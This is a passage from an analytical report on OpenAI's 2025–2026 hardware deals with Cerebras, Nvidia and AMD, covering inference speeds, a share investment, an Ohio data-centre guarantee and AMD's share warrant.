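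OpenAI's plan for its next model on Cerebras was much more ambitious. When it announced the GPT-5.6 family on 26 June, it said it would offer the largest version, Sol, on Cerebras at 750 tokens per second. The newsletter article *The Sol Also Rises* called this unexpected. On 13 August OpenAI opened a preview, called Ultrafast, to selected customers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) suggested using it for jobs such as finding the cause of an ongoing system failure.

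According to Cerebras (2026), this was the same Sol that OpenAI ran on GPUs, with the same weights and numerical precision, and its layers were split across several CS-3 systems. That counters the claim that wafers are useful only for small models. The cost remains in doubt, because OpenAI offered the service to few customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew.

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*). It also had an Ultrafast mode, but CNBC reported that this one ran on Nvidia GPUs. Cerebras's shares fell 20 percent that week, to their lowest since the company listed in May (杨, *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*). Investors feared that OpenAI was moving its most important inference back to Nvidia.

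Sam Altman replied on X that Friday, saying that Cerebras was a close partner and that the two companies were still working together on speed. Cerebras shares rose more than 10 percent at one point the following Monday.

Citi analysts left their revenue forecasts for Cerebras through 2028 unchanged. They thought it was too early to draw conclusions because they expected AI companies to launch their newest models on in-house chips first and move them to Cerebras or other outside providers later. They were more worried about Cerebras's profit margins.

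Citi's explanation fits what happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached Cerebras about seven weeks after OpenAI announced the model. But customers had to wait for Cerebras before they could use Ultrafast with GPT-5.6, while OpenAI could offer a mode of the same name for GPT-6.1 without Cerebras.

By November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which also had an Ultrafast mode. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol* lists its price but not the chips that run it, so the listing can't show whether OpenAI followed the path Citi described.

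### How much faster the wafers are

In its prospectus, Cerebras says its systems are "up to 15 times faster" than leading GPU-based ones on leading open models. This is the most favorable figure, and it is the company's own description of its best results. The speedup also depends on which GPU system is used for comparison.

Independent tests show how much software affects GPU speed. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis ran GLM-5 on a GB300 rack with conventional software and got at most 181 tokens per second for one user, with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. It then got 340 tokens per second on eight older B200 GPUs with TileRT, software that turns the whole decode stage into one continuous program. A machine 15 times as fast as the GB300 rack would be only 8 times as fast as the B200s with TileRT.

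TileRT has severe limits. When tested, it could serve only one request at a time on each eight-GPU server, and it supported few models. SemiAnalysis did not test a Cerebras system alongside the GPUs, so its results can't confirm or refute the figure of 15. But it accepted that Cerebras can run some models faster than any eight-GPU server could, whatever the software.

Other reported speeds are harder to compare. gentic.news reported that Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights, ran at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras, 6.7 times the speed of an unnamed GPU cloud service. 机器之心's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6 Sol被OpenAI加速了14倍* (2026) put the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's standard service at about 53 tokens per second.

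| Model | System | Tokens per second for one user | Date (2026) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | More than 1,000 | February | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 981 | May | gentic.news |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Cerebras | Up to 750 | August | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | GPUs | About 53 | August | 机器之心 |
| GLM-5 | Eight B200 GPUs with TileRT | 340 | August | SemiAnalysis (independent test) |
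| GLM-5 | GB300 rack, conventional software | 181 | August | SemiAnalysis (independent test) |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol make the best comparison because the model is the same. They account for OpenAI's claim that Ultrafast is up to 14 times as fast as Standard. The wafers explain only part of that difference. OpenAI's standard service puts many users in each batch to save money, so it runs at 53 tokens per second even though its GPUs could go faster. *The Sol Also Rises* put the faster mode that OpenAI already offered in Codex at about 100 tokens per second, and Ultrafast would be around seven times as fast as that.

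The gain on a whole task is also less than 14-fold. Cerebras reported that Ultrafast finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering assignments 5.6 times as fast as Standard. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, it was 6.9 times as fast. The rest of a task, such as reading the prompt and running other software, doesn't speed up when decode does. If decode became 14 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 5.6-fold gain would mean decode originally took about 88 percent of the time.

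### Nvidia's deal for Groq's technology

Nvidia responded to the demand for fast inference by signing a $20 billion licensing deal with Groq in December 2025. Groq's core team moved to Nvidia as part of the deal, according to 虎嗅网.

Groq's chips, known as LPUs, also keep a model's weights in SRAM. They are ordinary-sized and hold only about 500 MB each, so a 1,000 GB model would need about 2,000 of them. Their advantage over wafers is communication bandwidth. Xie and colleagues put the bandwidth of each new Groq chip's connections at 9.6 terabits per second, eight times that of an entire WSE-3.

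Nvidia can therefore split the work more finely. At its GTC conference in 2026, it presented a design that divides even the decode stage between GPUs and Groq chips, which must exchange data for every token. The WSE-3's narrow connections would make that very slow. Groq's chips now belong to the same product family as Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, a family StorageReview described as seven chips designed to work together.

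Nvidia's deal with Groq is strong evidence that GPUs alone don't meet the demand for speed, since Nvidia had good reason to say that they did. It isn't conclusive, because Nvidia may also have wanted to keep Groq's technology away from competitors and customers. Either way, buyers who want specialized chips for decode can now get them from Nvidia.

### Nvidia and Cerebras divide the work

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced that they would combine their machines, with each company's machines handling one stage of inference. NVIDIA (2026) called the arrangement a "multiyear strategic collaboration", and The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026) reported that the companies hadn't disclosed the financial terms.

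A request passes through the combined system in four steps:

1. Dynamo, Nvidia's open-source software for managing inference, assigns the request to machines. It takes into account which of them already hold useful parts of the key-value cache.
2. A GB300 NVL72 rack, which contains 72 Nvidia GPUs, carries out prefill and builds the cache for the prompt.
3. Cerebras software called KVPortal, running on the Nvidia side, sends the cache over an Ethernet network to the CS-3 systems, as explained by Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia and Cerebras Team Up to Split AI Inference in Two*.
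4. The CS-3 systems carry out decode and produce the answer.

The third step is the weak point. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) noted that any network delay in this design holds up the answer. At 150 GB per second, moving a 3 GB cache onto one wafer would take 20 milliseconds, long enough to generate 15 tokens at Ultrafast speed. Spreading the model over many wafers helps, because each wafer needs only the part of the cache for its own layers. But an AI agent may make hundreds of requests during a task, and each one could add another delay.

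The companies published no speed measurements or power figures with the announcement and named no customers, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). They said installation had begun in some customers' data centers and the system would be available through Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year. Later versions, planned for 2027, will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5.

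A similar system uses AMD's GPUs for prefill. In July, Cerebras's marketing chief claimed a fivefold gain in throughput from this combination in SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026). In November, Talpade reported in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (2026) that the system was in use and produced five times as many tokens per megawatt as CS-3 systems working alone, with no loss of speed. Amazon is building its own version with its Trainium chips.

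Cerebras made that measurement itself, over one afternoon, with a model of only 120 billion weights. It compared the combination with wafers alone, not with GPUs alone. Still, a fivefold gain would be hard to explain unless the wafers had been using most of their capacity on prompts, which GPUs process more efficiently. The measurement is the most direct evidence that the two stages belong on different chips.

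Investors welcomed the agreement with Nvidia. Cerebras's shares rose more than 19 percent that day, after closing the previous day about 46 percent below their listing price, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026). Tom O'Malley, an analyst at Barclays, said the agreement was further evidence that Cerebras's product was neither a fad nor technically flawed.

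### How well the matching claim holds up

Matching chips to work is only worthwhile if enough customers will pay for the difference in speed, and there are signs that they will. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, pointed to the higher prices that users already pay for fast modes. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis itself spent 80 percent of its AI budget on the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. That mode cost six times as much as the standard mode for at most 2.5 times the speed.

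OpenAI's prices also suggest that it isn't relying on smaller batches alone. TrustList lists Ultrafast for GPT-6.2 Sol at three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. In the SemiAnalysis example, a tenfold increase in speed cut each GPU's output to about a thirtieth, so an operator would have to charge about 30 times as much to earn the same from each GPU. If Ultrafast is still around ten times as fast as Standard, OpenAI must either have a cheaper way to provide the speed or be accepting much less income from its machines.

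The main argument against specialized chips is that demand changes. An operator can move GPUs between prefill, ordinary decode and fast decode by changing software settings, even from one hour to the next. With wafers, it has to decide at the time of ordering how much fast decode it will need. SemiAnalysis argued that buying too many leaves expensive machines idle, while buying too few means turning away the best-paying customers. GPUs can also run fast modes, which Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai have both offered using TileRT.

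OpenAI has taken on this risk through its take-or-pay contract with Cerebras. The partnership with Nvidia reduces the risk only for the GPUs, which an operator can switch to other work when fewer prompts come in, whereas the wafers have few other economical uses.

Most of OpenAI's work doesn't need chips built for fast inference. An estimate given to Reuters was that they would handle only about a tenth of the company's future inference, and training remains on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

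The claim that different chips suit different work is therefore strongest for decode, one stage of inference, and for customers who will pay several times the usual price for speed. Within that market, better GPU software and Groq's chips could both reduce Cerebras's lead. OpenAI is unusually well placed to judge because it has run Ultrafast modes on both kinds of hardware. The most important figure is each system's cost per million tokens when running the same model at the same speed.

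## The Nvidia letter of intent and what followed

Most of OpenAI's work runs on Nvidia chips. On 22 September 2025 the two companies announced a plan for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems and for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. They expected the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell.

Under the plan, OpenAI also named Nvidia a "preferred strategic compute and networking partner", and the companies agreed to coordinate their plans for future hardware and software. The partnership was not exclusive, and OpenAI announced its contract with AMD two weeks later.

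### How the money would have moved

Nvidia intended to buy OpenAI shares in steps, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. The announcement gave no share price and no amount for each step, but an even split would be $10 billion per gigawatt.

That is a small part of what a gigawatt costs. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), which took place in August 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of a 1 GW data center at about $60 billion. Nvidia could earn about $40 billion of that from Vera Rubin systems and the equipment that connects them. At those prices, each gigawatt would have involved three payments:

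1. OpenAI and its partners spend about $20 billion on the building, its power supply and other equipment.
2. They spend about $40 billion on Nvidia systems.
3. Nvidia buys about $10 billion of OpenAI shares, and OpenAI can put the money toward its data centers.

Nvidia would have spent about a quarter of its revenue from each gigawatt on OpenAI shares. At its mid-2026 gross margin of 75 percent, it would have kept about $20 billion per gigawatt after paying for production and the shares. Critics call such arrangements circular financing because the supplier provides part of the money its customer spends.

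The investment would have covered only a sixth of the cost of completing the 10 GW. OpenAI would still have needed about $500 billion from other sources.

### Talks without a contract

The companies had hoped to settle the details within weeks. On 2 December 2025, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told an investor conference, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement" (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). She said OpenAI wanted to buy directly from Nvidia but was still getting its systems through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

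Nvidia expected demand of about $500 billion for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems in 2025 and 2026. Kress said this figure did not include the new agreement with OpenAI, which analysts had estimated could bring in as much as $500 billion more.

In a quarterly filing, Nvidia also warned investors that there was "no assurance" it would complete the investment on the expected terms, or at all. The same warning covered planned investments of $10 billion in Anthropic and $5 billion in the chipmaker Intel, so it doesn't show that Nvidia had particular doubts about OpenAI. The version of the September announcement that OpenAI and Nvidia issued to investors had already listed the $100 billion among its "forward-looking statements", a legal label for plans that may not come true.

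Neither company explained the delay. Roytburg looked for an explanation in the risks Nvidia described in its filing. Nvidia has to order memory and other parts more than a year ahead, often under contracts it can't cancel. If a customer then fails to find enough electricity or money for its data centers, Nvidia may be left with equipment it can't sell. This risk may explain the delay, since it would give Nvidia a good reason to want firm orders from OpenAI before promising it $100 billion.

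The talks were still under way in early February 2026, when Reuters reported OpenAI's complaints about the speed of some Nvidia chips. OpenAI and Sam Altman publicly defended Nvidia.

Nvidia has generally answered such criticism by pointing to cost and flexibility. When an interviewer asked Kress in December whether specialized chips such as Google's were narrowing Nvidia's lead, Kress said "Absolutely not". On the August earnings call, Kress said that Vera Rubin delivered 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the best Blackwell systems and cut the cost of each token by a factor of 35. Neither figure measures how long each user has to wait, which was OpenAI's reported complaint.

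Huang came closer to addressing the complaint on the same call. Customers could add accelerators based on Groq's technology for very fast services, though this would lower total output and raise the cost per token. But he expected "the vast majority of the world's data centers" to use Vera Rubin alone. Reuters' source had also described the need as limited, at about a tenth of OpenAI's future inference. The complaint seems too narrow to have held up a 10 GW plan by itself.

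### The $30 billion stake

Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reported in June that a $30 billion equity stake had replaced the $100 billion letter of intent early in the year. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with that amount but can't confirm it, because they combine its investments in many companies.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that it paid in installments. From late January to 26 April 2026 it spent $18.6 billion on securities of private companies, according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026). That total would include any payment to OpenAI, which was a private company, so Nvidia can't have paid the full $30 billion during that quarter. It had promised a further $27 billion to various companies, subject to conditions, and expected to pay it by the end of its fiscal year in January 2027.

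By late August Nvidia had probably paid OpenAI most of the $30 billion. Kress told investors on the NVIDIA call that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories. If OpenAI had received no more than $18.6 billion of that, Nvidia would have had to put about $30 billion into the other laboratories, but it planned to invest only $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia spent enough on other companies' stock to cover the whole $30 billion. It bought $58.1 billion worth in the nine months to 25 October (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*).

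Under the letter, Nvidia would have invested more only as OpenAI deployed more Nvidia systems. The conditions on Nvidia's later commitments are less clear than the amount. They could include similar milestones or be ordinary requirements for completing a share purchase.

In practice, the $30 billion stake replaced the $100 billion plan. NVIDIA (2026) disclosed in its next quarterly filing that on 26 July it had $25 billion of outstanding commitments to buy shares in all companies combined. Completing the original plan would have taken another $70 billion for OpenAI alone. Nvidia may still choose to invest more, but it had no binding commitment of that size. Because the letter was generally not binding, the companies could let the investment plan lapse without formally canceling it.

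Nvidia could have afforded to invest the full $100 billion over several years, since its operations generated $50.3 billion in cash in the quarter to April. In August Huang said his only regret about investing in AI laboratories was not having invested "more and sooner", although Nvidia had planned to put $100 billion into OpenAI and then invested less.

### The guarantee in Ohio

That August, Nvidia also agreed to guarantee some of OpenAI's future payments for a huge data center campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant.

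SB Energy, a developer whose investors include OpenAI and the Japanese company SoftBank, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. NVIDIA (2026) announced that OpenAI would be the customer for 8 GW, in phases from 2028, and that Nvidia would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The 8 GW covers only the computers' power. SB Energy and SoftBank plan to build at least 10 GW of new power generation to support the campus.

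If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia must cover certain parts of its rent and electricity payments, up to a total of $105 billion. These guarantees apply to the first 4.25 GW, which SB Energy will build in nine phases. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for its phase begins, and Nvidia expects the amount to decline over the 20 years. OpenAI can end the guarantees early by obtaining a satisfactory credit rating.

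In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. OpenAI generally couldn't fill a building there with AMD GPUs or its own Jalapeño chips, even if they became cheaper to run. Nvidia also has an option to support about 3.8 GW more, but OpenAI can't require it to.

Kress said that AI laboratories needed this help because they were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". A lender financing a building over 20 years wants assurance that the tenant will still be paying rent in the 2040s. OpenAI can't yet offer that assurance on its own, but Nvidia has large profits and a much longer financial record.

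The guarantees cover only the site, its electricity and the building ("land, power and shell" in industry terms), not the computers. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the first 4.25 GW would need about $170 billion of Nvidia systems, and OpenAI could replace them several times during the lease.

*Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia was weighing a $250 billion guarantee for a 10 GW Ohio campus, along with $350 billion in financing for chips. The guarantee it later signed is less than half as large. Nvidia also signed preliminary agreements with large investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock. The agreements aim to raise more than $500 billion to help customers, not only OpenAI, pay for computers and other infrastructure. Nvidia warned that they might not lead to final contracts.

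The Ohio guarantee and the original plan involve similar sums, but they work very differently.

| | Letter of intent, September 2025 | Ohio guarantee, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's contribution | Up to $100 billion to buy shares | Up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults |
| Capacity | At least 10 GW | 4.25 GW, with an option for about 3.8 GW more |
| What Nvidia receives | OpenAI shares and sales of its systems | A campus almost entirely reserved for its systems |
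| First capacity expected | Second half of 2026 | 2028 |
| Binding | Generally not | Yes, subject to conditions |

The guarantee costs Nvidia little as long as OpenAI pays its bills. It also secures a site where OpenAI has very little freedom to use other suppliers, which the published terms of the letter did not. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia would have to make the payments just when one of its largest customers was in trouble. Kress argued that this risk was limited because other customers could use the same systems.

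Nvidia announced on 12 November, three months after signing, that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, and that Kress would serve as interim chief executive while remaining finance chief. *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation* (Revell, 2026) also reported the resignation, which followed news reports about Huang's private life. Those accounts do not connect the resignation to OpenAI. Nvidia's new board chair, Harvey Jones, said that the company's commitments to customers would continue without interruption.

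Kress could still affect how much more help Nvidia gives OpenAI. On 17 November she told analysts that it was "a lot of work" to decide which customers' data centers Nvidia should help finance, Osmonbekov reported. The analyst James Kisner expected her to continue Huang's strategy with slightly more caution. Nvidia's support for the Ohio campus was still $105 billion, so the company had apparently not used its option to cover the rest of the site.

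### What OpenAI had ordered and received

Kress said on Nvidia's August call that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 GW of Nvidia computing, with deployments continuing through 2030. This is more than the 10 GW in the letter, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The 12 GW includes capacity OpenAI already had, and some of the planned commitments may not be binding.

Kress's figure helps explain the 5 GW of Vera Rubin systems that OpenAI announced in February 2026. If the 5 GW had come on top of the letter's 10 GW, OpenAI's total would have been 15 GW, not counting its older machines. So either the 5 GW counted toward the original 10 GW, or the companies had dropped part of that plan.

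It's also unclear how much of the 12 GW is in Ohio. If Kress included the first 4.25 GW there, OpenAI's commitments elsewhere would be about 7.75 GW. None of the Ohio capacity was available in 2026. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Until then, it has to run its Nvidia systems at other sites, including those of Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon.

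OpenAI almost certainly did not have its first gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems by the end of October. Nvidia began production shipments in August and expected Vera Rubin to provide about 20 percent of its data center revenue for the quarter. In November, Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion. If the forecast was right, it sold about $21.5 billion of Vera Rubin systems that quarter. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that is a little over half a gigawatt for all of Nvidia's customers. Even at $25 billion, Nvidia's figure for a gigawatt of the older Blackwell systems, it would be less than 0.9 GW.

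OpenAI may well have received some Vera Rubin systems. Tech Times described it in June as an early customer that would get them in the fall. But Nvidia had orders from every major cloud company, and OpenAI would have needed a very large share of the next shipments to reach a gigawatt by early December. The systems also have to be installed and connected before they can run. The original target ran to the end of the year, so OpenAI had not yet missed it but was unlikely to meet it.

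Shortages could delay later deliveries as well. Nvidia said that supply would remain a bottleneck at least until the end of its fiscal year in January 2028. It expected revenue to grow by about 70 percent that year, while its customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100 percent. Amazon alone planned to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between the summer of 2026 and mid-2028, although some could serve OpenAI, which rents Nvidia chips from Amazon.

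OpenAI already had many older Nvidia systems, including the more than 100,000 GPUs it used to train GPT-6 Astra. These were probably from the Blackwell generation or earlier, because Astra was in use by September and Nvidia had only begun shipping Vera Rubin in August. On Nvidia's August call, Kress said the first 4.25 GW in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or one for every 2.8 kilowatts. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would need about 0.28 GW. The 100,000 figure covers only Astra's training, so it doesn't show which chips OpenAI used to train other GPT-6 models. For inference, OpenAI reportedly ran the fast mode of GPT-6.1 Sol on Nvidia GPUs, seven months after its complaints about the GPUs' speed became public.

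## The AMD agreement: six gigawatts and a warrant for AMD shares

OpenAI signed a purchase contract with AMD on 5 October 2025, less than two weeks after announcing its letter of intent with Nvidia. OpenAI planned to deploy 6 GW of AMD's Instinct GPUs over several chip generations, starting with 1 GW of the MI450 series in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy AMD shares for almost nothing, whereas Nvidia had offered to buy shares in OpenAI.

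OpenAI and AMD had already worked together on AMD's MI300X and MI350X chips, and they said they would now share technical expertise to improve their future products. The announcement, reprinted in I-Connect007's *AMD, OpenAI Announce Strategic Partnership to Deploy 6 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs* (2025), called AMD a "core strategic compute partner", a title similar to the one Nvidia had received two weeks earlier.

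### How much OpenAI has to buy

OpenAI has made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt of chips, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. AMD mentions no such commitment for the other five. OpenAI can buy the chips itself or through other companies, such as a cloud provider that installs them for OpenAI.

The warrant supports the view that the remaining 5 GW is optional. It is described partly as "an incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases", and OpenAI would have less need of an incentive if it had already promised to buy everything. But AMD did not publish the purchase contract with the filing, so the contract could contain minimum orders or cancellation fees that the filing leaves out.

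The AMD agreement covers six gigawatts, eight times the 750 MW in the Cerebras deal. OpenAI must pay Cerebras for all 750 MW whether or not it uses them. If only the first gigawatt from AMD is firm, OpenAI's firm commitment to AMD is a third larger than its commitment to Cerebras.

AMD did not publish a price. Its finance chief, Jean Hu, expected the agreement to bring in tens of billions of dollars, but that estimate is too vague to calculate a price per gigawatt.

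This arrangement suits OpenAI well because it can apparently stop after 1 GW and lose only the unearned part of the warrant. It might do so if AMD's later chips disappoint or if OpenAI's own chip turns out cheaper. AMD has to plan production without knowing whether OpenAI will buy most of the order.

### How the warrant works

The warrant lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at $0.01 each, or $1.6 million for all of them. To get each portion, OpenAI has to go through several steps:

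1. OpenAI, or a company buying for it, purchases enough Instinct GPUs to reach the next milestone. For the first portion, AMD must have delivered a full gigawatt of MI450-series chips.
2. AMD's share price reaches the target for that portion, and the shares meet other "stock performance thresholds" that AMD has not explained. The portion then vests.
3. OpenAI meets certain technical and commercial conditions. Until it does, it can't use even the shares that have vested.
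4. OpenAI pays for the shares in cash or gives up a few of them instead. At a share price of $453, it would give up about 3,500 of the 160 million.
5. AMD issues the shares within five business days, or after any antitrust review that the purchase requires.

AMD removed the vesting schedule and the list of technical and commercial conditions from the public copy of the warrant, so the number of portions, their sizes and most of the price targets are unknown.

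| | First portion | Final portion |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1 GW of the MI450 series delivered | 6 GW of Instinct GPUs bought in total |
| AMD share price | Not published | $600 |
| Number of shares | Not published | Not published |
| Technical and commercial conditions | Not published | Not published |

An even split would give OpenAI about 27 million shares per gigawatt, but AMD may have tied more of the shares to the later purchases to encourage OpenAI to make them.

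The announcement partly describes the unpublished conditions, referring to milestones OpenAI must achieve "to enable AMD deployments at scale". These could include getting its models to run well on AMD's software or securing data centers for the chips. AMD would not want to give OpenAI shares for GPUs that it bought but never used.

The warrant expires on 5 October 2030, and any shares OpenAI has not fully earned by then are canceled. Unearned shares are also canceled if AMD ends the purchase contract early because of a breach by OpenAI. In both cases, the warrant exercises automatically for the shares OpenAI has already earned, so it does not lose them. To earn all the shares, OpenAI would have to buy an average of about 1.5 GW a year in the four years after shipments began.

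OpenAI has no votes or dividends until it exercises the warrant. It would then hold ordinary AMD shares with full voting rights, unlike the non-voting shares it can get from Cerebras. It can generally sell them on the open market, but it needs AMD's consent to sell them privately to anyone on a confidential list of restricted buyers.

### What the shares could be worth

When the companies announced the deal, AMD had 1.62 billion shares and a market value of $267 billion, according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. That is about $165 a share, so the price had to more than triple to reach the final target of $600.

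AMD's share price had reached $453.46 by 23 November 2026. *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026) valued the 160 million AMD shares under OpenAI's warrant at $72.6 billion. At $600 a share, they would be worth $96 billion.

For tax purposes, AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the warrant as a discount on the chips. If OpenAI earned every share, the discount would average about $12 billion per gigawatt at the November share price. AMD's shareholders would bear the cost because each of their shares would be a smaller part of the company. If OpenAI alone exercised its whole warrant, it would own about 8.8 percent of AMD.

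Scott points out that shareholders suffer this loss only if AMD sells a great many chips and its share price rises. This is reassuring for the final portion of the warrant, but for the earlier portions the reassurance depends on price targets that AMD has not disclosed, and the November price may already be well above some of them. AMD's shares can also rise for reasons that have little to do with OpenAI. For instance, sales of its ordinary server processors more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

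### Helios and the MI455X

The MI455X is AMD's MI450-series GPU for large AI systems. AMD installs it in Helios, a rack of many GPUs that work as one machine, much like Nvidia's GB300 and Vera Rubin racks.

On AMD's November earnings call, translated in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), chief executive Lisa Su said the MI455X was ahead of competing chips in computing speed, memory capacity and the bandwidth of connections between racks. She also said Helios led in memory bandwidth and in connections within the rack. She named no competing product and gave no figures, so the size of any lead over Vera Rubin is unclear.

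If Su is right, the extra memory would let each GPU decode larger batches, and the extra bandwidth would raise the maximum speed for each user. Faster connections within the rack would help when several GPUs share a large model and must exchange results.

AMD has also competed on cost. With its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) claimed that Helios offered "leadership inference tokens per dollar". OpenAI had said in February that Nvidia gave it the best performance per dollar, but neither company had begun shipping its new racks then. By the end of 2026, OpenAI could compare the two systems on its own models.

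OpenAI has said little about what it will run on Helios. According to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the companies are adapting "GPT-class workloads" to the MI455X with Triton (OpenAI's tool for programming GPUs) and ROCm (AMD's software for running them). "GPT-class workloads" could cover both training and inference, and AMD sells the chip for both. OpenAI still has to do some work to move models from Nvidia's software.

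The MI455X is a general-purpose GPU, so unlike Cerebras's wafers and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, it could in principle take over most of the work OpenAI now does on Nvidia's chips. The AMD agreement therefore has more to do with resilience than with matching chips to particular work.

AMD may later offer specialized chips too. In November 2026 it was buying Taalas, which designs chips for low-latency inference, and planned to use Taalas's technology across AMD's products. Nvidia had made a similar deal with Groq.

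### What AMD had delivered by December 2026

AMD started deliveries on time. Su said on 3 November that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume during the third quarter, which ended on 26 September. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that OpenAI was among the customers that had already brought their first Helios racks online. OpenAI had expected to begin using Helios in the fourth quarter, so its racks were on time.

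However, the original announcement gave a date only for starting the first gigawatt. The companies gave no date for completing it, and AMD was probably still far from finishing at the end of September.

AMD's revenue gives a rough upper limit on the computing capacity it sold OpenAI in the third quarter. Its data center business had revenue of $8.5 billion that quarter. AMD expected AI revenue to overtake server processor revenue in the fourth quarter, so AI must have accounted for less than half of the $8.5 billion, or under $4.3 billion. Nvidia charges about $40 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. At that price, AMD's third-quarter AI sales would have covered about a tenth of a gigawatt, and even at $10 billion per gigawatt they would have covered less than half of one. Those sales also included older chips and went to many customers besides OpenAI.

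None of the warrant had vested by 26 September, according to AMD's quarterly report, as cited in International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). RTÉ reported at the signing that the first portion would vest after the initial shipment of MI450 chips, but under the terms in AMD's filing, it vests only after AMD has delivered the full gigawatt.

AMD nevertheless recorded a charge of $1,097 million that quarter, its first for OpenAI's warrant and a similar one it gave Meta in February 2026. Reuters attributed the charge to the start of deliveries, according to Colliander (2026), *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*. The charge reduced AMD's reported profit by 66 cents a share but used no cash.

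On 23 November AMD registered 337 million shares with the securities regulator so that their holders could resell them. These include OpenAI's 160 million, but registration alone doesn't allow OpenAI to sell them. AMD said it did not expect either warrant to become exercisable before mid-January 2027.

That could mean AMD did not expect to complete the first gigawatt by then. But OpenAI must also meet the technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise any shares, so an unmet condition could have the same effect. AMD plans to say more in 2027 about when it expects customers to meet the vesting conditions.

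Deliveries should grow quickly from the end of 2026. Su expected many more Helios racks in the fourth quarter, when HPE, Dell, Lenovo and other manufacturers would begin shipping them. AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion for that quarter, up from $13.4 billion in the third. It expected total revenue to grow more than 80 percent in 2027, with AI revenue growing even faster.

OpenAI will have to compete for those racks. Meta's agreement is also for up to 6 GW, and the final portion of its warrant has the same $600 share-price target, according to AMD's February filing, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Anthropic plans to deploy up to 2 GW, and Microsoft and Oracle are buying Helios too. An analyst on the November call put AMD's planned deployments for 2027 at roughly 3 GW. OpenAI and Meta alone would need to buy about that much every year to earn their warrants in full.

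Su said AMD was working with its suppliers to obtain more wafers, memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins a GPU to its memory. Nvidia needs many of the same parts, so a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could delay GPU deliveries to OpenAI from both companies.

Su was more confident about data centers, saying that AMD already knew where its GPUs would go in 2027. OpenAI can't put many of them in its planned Ohio campus, which it has agreed to reserve almost entirely for Nvidia's systems.

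OpenAI also chose AMD's EPYC processors as the host processors for its first custom accelerators. These general-purpose chips manage each machine and pass work to the accelerators. EPYC purchases don't count toward the warrant, which depends only on purchases of Instinct GPUs.

### The TensorWave contract

Some of OpenAI's AMD capacity will come from TensorWave, a Las Vegas cloud company that uses only AMD GPUs. On 16 November 2026, TensorWave announced that it would provide OpenAI with 457 MW of MI455X capacity for six years. TensorWave was the first cloud company of its kind that the partners had publicly named as a provider under the AMD agreement, according to *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026).

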